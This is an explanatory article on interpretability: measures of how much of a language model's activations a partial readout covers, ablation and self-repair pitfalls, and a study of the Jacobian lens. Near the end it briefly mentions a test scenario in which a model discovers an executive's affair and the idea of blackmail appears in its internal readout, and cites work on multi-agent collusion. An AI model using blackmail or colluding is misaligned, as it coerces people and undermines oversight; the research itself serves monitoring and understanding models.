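# What partial readouts of a language model's internals leave out

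## What a partial readout is, and four ways to measure what it covers

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. It does this through billions of multiplications, whose intermediate results come without labels. Interpretability research tries to work out what those results mean. Many of its tools take the numbers in a model at one moment of its processing and turn them into something a person can read, such as a short list of words. Such a tool is called a readout.

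Most readouts are partial. A recent example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic presented in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The part of the model's activity that the lens puts into words accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, yet much of the model's unwritten reasoning passes through that part. How much of a model a readout covers therefore depends on what one measures, and for the same tool on the same model, the result can range from nearly nothing to nearly everything.

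### How a transformer carries information

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on because it is small.

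The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads compare the current token position with earlier ones and copy information across from the positions that match, which is how anything about one word reaches the place where the model is working on another. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time, using a few thousand simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule as

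r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the attention heads added and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP added. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Every later layer reads from the same sum. If layer 4 writes an intermediate result into it, layer 9 can still use that result, unless something in between has subtracted it again.

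After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. So a direction in the final residual stream has a clear interpretation, given by the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers. The model includes no similar way to interpret directions in its middle layers, and readouts are attempts to provide one.

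### Features, and how they can outnumber the dimensions

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property or concept. For example, if a direction represents "this text is in French", how far an activation extends along it indicates how strongly the activation represents that property.

An activation of 768 numbers can hold more than 768 features. Only 768 directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but features do not have to be perpendicular, provided that few of them are active at once. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn 120 degrees apart on a flat page, can represent three features in two dimensions. If only the first feature is present, the activation is the first arrow, and measuring it along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½. Ignoring the negative readings leaves the right feature. If two features are present, each reads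 ½ instead of 1, so we can identify the right features but not their correct amounts. If all three are present in equal amounts, the arrows cancel and all three readings are 0.

Three features thus fit into two dimensions as long as they rarely occur together. Larger spaces can hold a great many features with little interference, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, compared with ½ for the arrows on the page. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and hypothesize that models store information this way. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation breaks down into features in many ways, so the features a tool reports depend partly on the dictionary it uses.

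### Why "what fraction?" has no single answer

Some readouts also let us rebuild an approximate activation, usually written x̂, from the features they report. The difference between the true activation x and this approximation, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Sparse autoencoders are one example. They are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. A detector that only gives a score for "French" produces no reconstruction to compare with x.

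The fraction of a model that a readout covers depends on how coverage is measured, as a much-studied case shows. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small sentences that first mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off just as John is giving something to somebody. The model correctly supplies the other name, "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. They traced the answer back through the model and found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for it. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. A circuit is a partial account of the model's computation, while a readout is a partial account of an activation, but finding out how much either one leaves out requires the same choice of measure.

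The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The paper counts each head separately at each token position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the model. The circuit also reproduces 87% of the model's performance on the task. All three figures are correct, but a coverage figure is meaningful only when its measure is specified. Four measures are in common use.

### Variance explained

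Activations differ from one token to the next. Variance explained is the share of those differences that the reconstruction reproduces:

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, ‖·‖² is squared length, and E is an average over many tokens. A reconstruction that always returns the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Even a dictionary of meaningless directions would explain some of the variance. If variance were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, 25 directions chosen at random would capture 25/768 of it, or about 3%, and a procedure that picks the 25 best-fitting directions out of tens of thousands would capture more. A fair measure of coverage is therefore the variance explained minus what a random set of the same size explains. The tenth for the Jacobian lens already has this baseline subtracted.

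Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives an example without such a control. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations in the Mary-and-John task. All 1,024 features together explained 99.7% of the variance, and fifteen features that seemed to stand for particular names as the indirect object explained 31%. This is a small study by one independent researcher, and the autoencoder was trained and tested only on sentences of this type, in which names are among the few things that vary. The fifteen features would very likely explain much less of the variance on ordinary text, since variance explained always depends on the text as well as the tool.

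A more basic limit is that it measures only size. A later layer can multiply a small component by a large weight and a large component by zero.

### Share of features or weights

Another approach is to count parts:

share of parts = parts the readout accounts for / all parts of the same kind

The parts may be features, neurons, heads or individual weights. This measure is simple and easy to check, but the result depends on the choice of unit, as with the 18% and 1.1% figures above. Arora and colleagues found a starker example when they looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. When they counted entries of the MLP's output vector instead of neurons, the circuits for the same model and behaviour were about a hundred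 times larger.

Counting parts also gives each one equal weight and omits whatever the researchers chose not to count. The count of 26 heads excludes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running when they studied the heads. When they switched off every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Causal share

Causal share is the fraction of an effect on the model's output that passes through the visible part of the activation. Measuring it requires an intervention, usually ablation. This means removing a component during a run, for instance by replacing it with zero or its average, and recording what changes.

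For general text, the usual version is loss recovered. Loss is a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. Run the model three times: untouched, with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation, and with the activation ablated. Then

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_readout) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 originally, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 8.0 after ablation. The readout recovers 4.5 of the 5.0 that ablation added, or 90%. If a harsher kind of ablation raised the last loss to 13.0, the score would rise to 95%, although the readout had not changed. A high score may only mean that the ablated model performs very badly.

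Circuit researchers use the same kind of fraction and call it faithfulness. They keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the model, and measure how much of the performance remains. For the Mary-and-John task, they measure performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 in the full model and was 0.46 lower with only the 26 heads working normally, which gives the 87%.

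The reverse test removes the visible part and keeps everything else, and its result can disagree with the first test's. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Performance stays at 100% if we keep one circuit and ablate everything else, and also if we remove that circuit and keep the rest. The circuit's causal share is therefore 100% on the first test and 0% on the second. Munigety's fifteen features tend towards this pattern. Removing all of them at once lowered the average logit difference by a tenth, from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly.

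### Task coverage

Causal share concerns one effect at a time. Someone who wants to rely on a readout across many situations needs to know how often the decisive information passes through it:

task coverage = tasks in a stated set that the visible part decides / all tasks in the set

In practice, one changes or ablates the visible part on each task and checks whether the answer changes. This requires a cut-off, since performance on many tasks will get somewhat worse without failing completely. The result also depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses fourteen tasks for one such test of the Jacobian lens, and the result could be different with other tasks.

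### One activation, several answers

A small invented example shows how widely the measures can differ. Suppose an activation has a total variance of 100. The readout reports one coordinate, s, perfectly, but another, h, is hidden from it. The remaining coordinates vary a lot, but nothing later in the model uses them. All the coordinates vary independently around zero. The model computes two outputs from this activation. The first is 3s + h, and the second is h.

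| Part of the activation | Variance | Contribution to variance of 3s + h | Contribution to variance of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible coordinate s | 6 | 3² × 6 = 54 | 0 |
| Hidden coordinate h | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unused coordinates | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 10 |

The readout explains 6% of the variance. If the activation has 768 dimensions, a random direction would explain 0.13% on average, so the readout explains about 5.9 percentage points more than that. It covers one of the 768 coordinates, or one of two if we count only those that matter.

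For the output 3s + h, the visible part supplies 54 of 64 units, or 84%. Loss recovered is also 84% if squared error is the loss, since the loss is 64 with everything ablated and 10 with only s kept, and (64 − 10)/64 ≈ 0.84. For the output h, the visible part supplies nothing. A researcher who tested only 3s + h would therefore conclude that the readout captures most of what matters, while one who tested only h would discard it.

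Task coverage depends on how often the model is given each kind of task. If one task in ten depends on s alone and the other nine depend on h alone, coverage is 10%. If the proportions were reversed, coverage would be 90%, even with the same model and tool.

So far we have assumed that s and h are independent. In real activations they rarely would be, because earlier layers write many things in response to the same text. For example, a recipe will raise one coordinate for cooking and another for lists of ingredients. Suppose that across ordinary text h equals s plus independent variation with a variance of 4. The variance of h is still 6 + 4 = 10, but s now predicts 60% of it. Since the second output is h, s also predicts 60% of the variation in that output. But changing s in the activation while holding h fixed does not change the second output, so the causal share of s in that output is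 still zero.

The correlation also raises the variance of the first output, 3s + h, from 64 to 100. Of that, 54 comes from s, 10 from h, and 36 from the correlation between them, so the 36 can't be assigned to either coordinate alone. As a predictor, s now accounts for 96% of the first output's variance, while its own contribution is 54%.

A readout of s would do very well on any test that compares its reports with the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Only an intervention could show that the second output ignores s. Munigety found some sign of this gap in real features. Among ten features for names, those that responded most exclusively to their own name tended to have smaller effects when removed (a correlation of −0.56). With ten data points, a correlation of that size turns up by chance almost one time in ten, so this is weak evidence.

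### Other components step in

Interventions also have problems. If other parts of the model make up for what an ablation removes, the measured effect will be too small.

Wang and colleagues found this by accident. Three of their 26 heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence. To check that they hadn't missed any similar heads, they ablated all three at once, expecting the circuit to fail. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that hadn't been copying the name before started copying it. Wang and colleagues listed eight of these backup heads. Judging by the ablation alone, one would attribute only about 5% of the effect to the name movers, although in the undisturbed model the name reached the output mainly through them.

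The same paper shows how hard this can be to detect when the intact circuit imitates the model well. It compares the circuit with the full model after the same heads are removed from both. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them. That guess has not held up as a general explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The paper compared two estimates of a layer's importance. One is the direct effect, the amount that the layer's own output adds to the score of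 the most likely word. The other is the fall in that score when the layer is ablated. Ablation should also harm any later layer that builds on the missing output, so one would expect the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect. On most prompts and in most layers, it was smaller. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the change in the score of the correct next word minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and extremely noisy. The amount of repair for the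 same head could vary greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model predicted the next word better without the head.

Some of this apparent repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other heads' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the effect to this rescaling, but they warn against taking the figure as precise. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron stops reacting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

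It is hard to say what causal share to assign to a component when later components can largely compensate for its loss. Researchers can prevent this compensation by clamping, which holds all later components at their values from an undisturbed run. Clamping isolates the component's direct effect, but it also blocks the component's legitimate effects through later layers. Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about compensation when the goal is to find which heads belong in a circuit, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that their effects still stand out after partial repair. Compensation is a bigger problem for someone who wants a percentage, because the percentage depends on the size of the effect.

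### Activations outside the normal range

An ablated activation may also be unlike any that occur in normal use. Rushing and Nanda point out that the resulting combination of internal values might be impossible to produce with any input. Training did not teach the model to behave sensibly in such a state.

Zero is often a bad replacement for this reason. Suppose the coordinate s still has a variance of 6 but is normally around 50 instead of zero. Setting it to zero moves it about twenty standard deviations from its usual value. The model is then reacting to a bizarre input, so the damage doesn't measure how much information s carried. Wang and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when zero ablation gave them noisy results, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They used average values instead, computed over similar sentences with three unrelated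 names. This removes the information about which name is the answer but keeps the information that a name comes next.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes two effects an ablation can have. It can delete information, as intended, or it can "spoof" later components by feeding them a misleading value. Even an unusual replacement value does not spoof if the later layers treat it just as they would treat the original. One remedy the paper discusses is to train a model with dropout from the start, so that zero comes to signal that a component is off, but this helps little with models that already exist.

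Compensation makes a component's share look too small, and spoofing tends to make it look too large. Both can occur in the same experiment, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much all this matters by varying the test on the same 26 heads. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages and treating each token position separately. Other reasonable methods gave results above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model does, or below 0%, meaning that it scored the wrong name higher.

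Several seemingly minor choices changed the score. Cutting individual connections between components, instead of replacing a component's whole output, raised it substantially. Taking the replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average tended to lower it, and so did ablating at every token position. Averaging over more sentences raised it. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure, so their published percentages are not comparable.

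The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 for the full model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. If the percentage is calculated for each sentence first (75% and 200%), the average is 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores from the same data when they calculated the percentages first.

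Part of this variation has a sensible explanation. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers whose exact algorithm is known because a program was compiled into their weights. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but useless when its values are replaced with those from another input, which leaves the information intact. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things. As Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In the Mary-and-John case, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce the answer, including the decision that a name should come next, while using averages over similar sentences tests only how the model picks the right name once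 that is settled.

That explanation does not account for how widely the circuit's score varied from one prompt to the next, even with the method held fixed. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference, which the score divides by, was close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others. The 87% average is therefore weak evidence about any single answer, and people often consult a readout to explain a single answer.

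## The Jacobian lens: a tenth of the variance, most of the silent reasoning

The Jacobian lens is a readout for single answers. It turns one activation into a ranked list of words, and researchers take the top words as a description of what the model is working with at that point. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", it first has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens readout at the middle layers. An intermediate is a concept like this one, which the model computes on the way to an answer but doesn't write.

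### How the lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues derive the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* from a question about causes. If we nudge the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t, what happens to the activation after the last layer? The nudge passes through all the remaining layers, and attention can also carry it to later positions t′. As long as it is small, the result is roughly proportional to it, and the proportions form a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian:

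∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each entry of the Jacobian gives how much one number of the final activation changes per unit change in one number of the earlier activation. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into changes in token scores.

This matrix differs from one prompt to another. A nudge towards "spider" might raise the score of "eight" in a sentence about legs and the score of "silk" in a sentence about webs. Across many contexts, though, it should make the model likelier to say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues wanted this general tendency, so they averaged the Jacobian over starting positions, over the current and all later output positions, and over 1,000 prompts resembling the general text that models first train on:

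J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], averaged over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

This gives one matrix per layer. The readout skips the remaining layers and uses the matrix in their place:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. The matrix takes a lot of computation, but only once per model, and each reading afterwards takes one multiplication per layer. In tests on Sonnet 4.5, a lens averaged over just ten prompts beat two older lenses, and using up to 1,000 improved it modestly. Some details of the recipe can vary. For Sonnet 4.5, for example, the default version stops one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

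Each token t also gets its own direction in activation space, its lens vector:

v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t

where u_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the linear part of the final rescaling. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains what is special about this direction. A small push d changes the token's score by v_t · d on average, and among pushes of equal length this is largest when d points along v_t. The lens vector is therefore the most efficient direction for making the model say the token, averaged over contexts.

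*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses the lens to look for information that the model doesn't output but could if asked. The lens measures something narrower, the average effect of small changes to the model's internals. It can therefore miss a concept that affects the output only through large changes, or one that makes the model output the concept's name only in rare contexts.

### Why the J-space is small

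Sonnet 4.5 has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, and its lens vectors typically span the whole stream. If we could use any number of them, with any weights, we could rebuild every activation exactly, and the lens would cover 100% of the variance.

The J-space is small because Gurnee and colleagues limit how many lens vectors may be active at once. For a limit k, it is the set of all sums

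a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

where the k vectors may be any from the vocabulary. They usually set k to 25 or less and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting shape is a collection of cones, one for each possible set of k vectors. Adding two points of the J-space can produce a point outside it, since the sum may need up to 50 vectors.

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. Finding the nearest point exactly would require trying every set of 25 tokens in the vocabulary, so Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, a search that adds vectors one at a time. This search can miss the best set, in which case the true J-space component would be somewhat larger than the one they report.

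The size of the component depends strongly on k, as the three arrows in a plane from the previous section show. A point halfway between two of the arrows is 60 degrees from each. With k = 1, the best single arrow reproduces a quarter of the point's squared length, because cos² 60° = ¼. With k = 2, those two arrows reproduce all of it.

### What the tenth depends on

Even meaningless directions explain some of the variance, sometimes a large share. If we draw many points in all directions around the three arrows, the nearest single arrow reproduces 71% of their squared length on average. If we turn the arrows by a random angle, we get 71% again. The arrows' directions are unrelated to where the points lie, so their excess over the random control is zero.

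For real activations, Gurnee and colleagues used the random control to choose k, the number of lens vectors. They added lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a vector from an equally large random set would. In the workspace layers, which span about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. They then set k to each layer's median and subtracted the variance explained by the random set from the variance explained by the lens vectors. The difference never exceeded 10%.

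Up to the chosen k, each lens vector adds more than its random counterpart, so the excess grows. Beyond that point it shrinks. The chosen k therefore gives roughly the largest excess possible at a typical position, so the tenth is unlikely to be a result of setting the limit too low. Without the subtraction, the share of variance keeps rising with k. "A tenth" is a reasonable summary of how much better lens vectors do than random ones, but the total variance that 25 lens vectors reproduce is larger.

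The excess over random also depends on how the random directions are drawn. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and directions drawn evenly from the whole space will mostly miss the ones with the most variance. Suppose the lens vectors explain 14% of the variance and evenly drawn directions explain 5%, an excess of 9 points. Random directions drawn to match the activations' own spread might explain 10%, which would reduce the excess to 4 points. Gurnee and colleagues used this stricter kind of control elsewhere in the paper to test features from sparse autoencoders.

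The percentage of variance explained also depends on what counts as variance. If all activations share a large constant part, subtracting it first changes the result. Suppose the constant part has a squared length of 900 and the part that changes from token to token has 100, of which a readout reproduces 10. That is 10% of the changing part but 1% of the total. Another option is whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction and a few directions don't dominate the result. Gurnee and colleagues used whitening for the oracle lens, an experimental extension that describes activations of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in short phrases. It explained 31% of the whitened variance. This doesn't mean that phrases cover three times as much as single tokens, because the model, the vectors and the scale are all different.

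### How many things fit in at once

Twenty-five active lens vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have their own token and so their own vector. To count something closer to ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any workspace layer.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any given comma. That number stayed flat as the list went on, with older words dropping out. A single layer held only one or two words, so the total of about six depends on different layers holding different words.

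When the list came from one category, by contrast, nearly all 80 animal names were present after the first few animals, including those the model had not yet read. The count can exceed 25 only because it pools the top 25 words from each of several layers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model is representing the category through the lens vectors of its members, which seems right, since it can't be remembering words it hasn't seen. When the list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word pushed out most of the animals.

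They also measured how sharply the lens readout of each sparse autoencoder feature concentrates on a few tokens. The readout for a feature about numerical limits, for instance, is clearly "limit" in several languages, while the readout for a loop variable in code is a jumble of unrelated tokens. At most about 15% of the features in a layer passed this test, after excluding those that merely promote the next word. The features that failed were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping.

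The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache question the capacity figure of 25 in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They point out that 25 is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, and they suspect that the method inflates the number because several tokens can describe facets of the same thing. While they wrote, Anthropic was still revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. The analyses it added include the count of one or two coherent ideas per layer.

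Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether two contents compete for space. Anthropic then added an experiment in which the model copied a sentence while concentrating on two things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, hardly interfered with each other. At tokens where one was in the lens's top ten, the other was too in 46% of cases, against 53% in a control. With a concept and an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9%, against 29% in the control, and the problem's answer reached the top five in 72% of trials instead of 95%. This supports a limited capacity, but the limit seems to depend on how much work a task requires as well as on the number of items.

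In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long worry that the count could be too low. They write for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the potential for consciousness in AI. They imagine a "W-space" containing everything that actually plays the role the paper ascribes to the J-space. Some of its concepts may have no token, so the lens would not count them. Both objections are plausible, and both can be true, because tokens can duplicate some concepts and omit others. We can therefore infer little about the model's own capacity from the number 25.

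### A small component with large effects

In its summary for general readers, Anthropic describes J-space patterns as causally mediating the model's reasoning "despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations". The main evidence comes from swaps. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V, find how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the amounts:

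c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c. The pseudoinverse is necessary because lens vectors may not be perpendicular. Suppose both have length 1, their cosine is ½, and the relevant part of the activation is 5 units of "spider" plus 1 of "ant". Dot products would give 5.5 and 3.5, because each includes part of the other vector's contribution, while the pseudoinverse gives 5 and 1. The swap changes these to 1 and 5 without changing anything perpendicular to the two vectors. In the example about legs, it changes the model's answer from "8" to "6".

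That shows lens vectors can change an answer, but the rest of the activation might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore needed a representation of each concept that didn't come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component with k = 16 and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

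The model had to think of, say, a sport and name it. The swap replaced its choice with another sport, and a trial counted as a success if the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the swap exchanged | Target in top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the comparison of 59% with 5% measures the effect per unit of length, not each part's contribution in an undisturbed run. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the remainder is normally almost four times as long as the component. To partly address this concern, we can look at another experiment, in which they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected.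 The J-space component produced reports of the planted concept nearly as often as the lens vectors did, while the remainder produced few even at several times the strength.

Measurements of the model's weights suggest how such a small component can have such a large effect. In the workspace layers, the next MLP's output for a lens vector is up to about ten times as large as for a random direction of the same length. At a tenfold gain, a component a quarter as long as the whole vector would contribute roughly two and a half times as much to that output as the remainder, if the remainder behaves like a random direction. This calculation is rough because the real gain depends on what else the activation contains. Butlin and colleagues object that the lens is designed to find directions with large effects on later outputs, so we should expect it to find influential ones. Their objection applies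 more to the gain than to the swaps, which change specific answers in the predicted way.

The lens is built to measure something close to the model's ability to name a concept, so reasoning with a concept that the model never names is a harder test.

### What the clamp rules out

For this test, Gurnee and colleagues used two-hop prompts, where the model needs one fact to look up another, as with the spider and its legs. On 50 such prompts, swapping the lens vectors of the intermediate produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than a swap of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the swap worked simply because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", both swaps should work at the same layers.

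They then separated the J-space component from the remainder again, this time with a probe for each intermediate. To make a probe for China, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different questions about it, and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. With k = 25, the J-space component explained about 10–15% of a probe's variance. (Neither this range nor the 6–7% for concept vectors is an excess over a random control, so they aren't directly comparable with the tenth for whole activations.)

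On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space components gave the new answer 61% of the time, about the same as the 60% for ordinary lens vectors. Swapping the remainders still gave the new answer 28% of the time.

The remainder could have this effect in two ways. Later layers might use it directly, or they might compute "France" from the new remainder and write it into the J-space, which then changes the answer. To distinguish these, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the lens coordinates for the concept while they swapped the remainder. Clamping lowered the success rate from 28% to 6%, so about four fifths of the remainder's effect depended on a change in those coordinates. In the sport-naming task, clamping reduced the remainder's effect from 5% to zero.

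The clamp rules out a strong independent route from the remainder to the answer that can override whatever is in the J-space. It doesn't quite show that the remainder contributes nothing in normal operation, because holding the coordinates at their old values also preserves the evidence for the old answer. A direct route might be too weak to override that evidence but still help when both parts of the activation agree.

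The result also holds better for some concepts than others. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps in which the same concept had to serve several purposes, such as finding France's capital, language and continent. Only 76 succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps tended to fail when the lens had shown little of the original concept beforehand. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. "Most of the silent reasoning" is a fair description for two-hop questions about things with familiar one-word names, but it is much less certain in other cases.

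### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The Jacobian lens is related to two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It therefore works well near the end of the model, where little computation remains, and badly in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a linear map plus a constant for each layer so that the resulting predictions match the model's final ones.

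This training goal makes the tuned lens less suited to studying intermediate steps. Early activations often contain clues to the final answer before the model has worked it out, and a map trained to predict the answer will use them. On one two-hop prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" can still appear lower in the tuned lens's list, but someone reading only the top word would think the model had the answer all along.

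Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts with known single-token intermediates. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate highest on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the prompts about poetry and word association, where the next token at the chosen position was a newline or a full stop. On two-hop tasks, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

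The ranking reverses if the goal is to predict the next word. The tuned lens is best at every layer, as expected, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. In the earliest layers, however, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant, which is the same for every input and improves the prediction without using the activation. Accurate predictions of a model's output are therefore poor evidence that a readout has found the steps leading to it.

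The tests did use the type of concept that suits the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens very useful in practice, and in later layers it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens.

### Concepts without a token of their own

The lens can only name concepts that have a token. In one test scenario, a model discovers an executive's affair in his emails, and the idea of blackmail shows up in the lens as the fragment "black". "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" at best. A reader may guess these from context but could miss an idea that no token comes close to.

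Gurnee and colleagues built another readout, the template lens, to see how much this matters. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without containing it. They then averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages and calculated the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. Passages can lead up to a word of any length, so "photosynthesis" gets a single direction. When the intermediate in a two-hop prompt was a longer word, the Jacobian lens did much worse at reading and swapping it, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens could also replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

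Much of what the Jacobian lens misses here is therefore in the model and usable. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer, and it ranks certain words near the top of its list whether or not they are relevant. The oracle lens doesn't fix the vocabulary in advance. For the blackmail scenario, it produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him". However, it needs two extra trained models.

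Even with a perfect vocabulary, a list of words doesn't show how they fit together. The list "dog", "man", "bite" would be the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model may have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The lens has no tokens for these roles. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that the model organises its concepts in a richer way that the lens doesn't show.

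There are also positions where the top words make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues say this is not typical in the workspace layers, but they have not measured how often it happens. Such lists could reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a short name, or real information that people don't recognise.

### The silent first third

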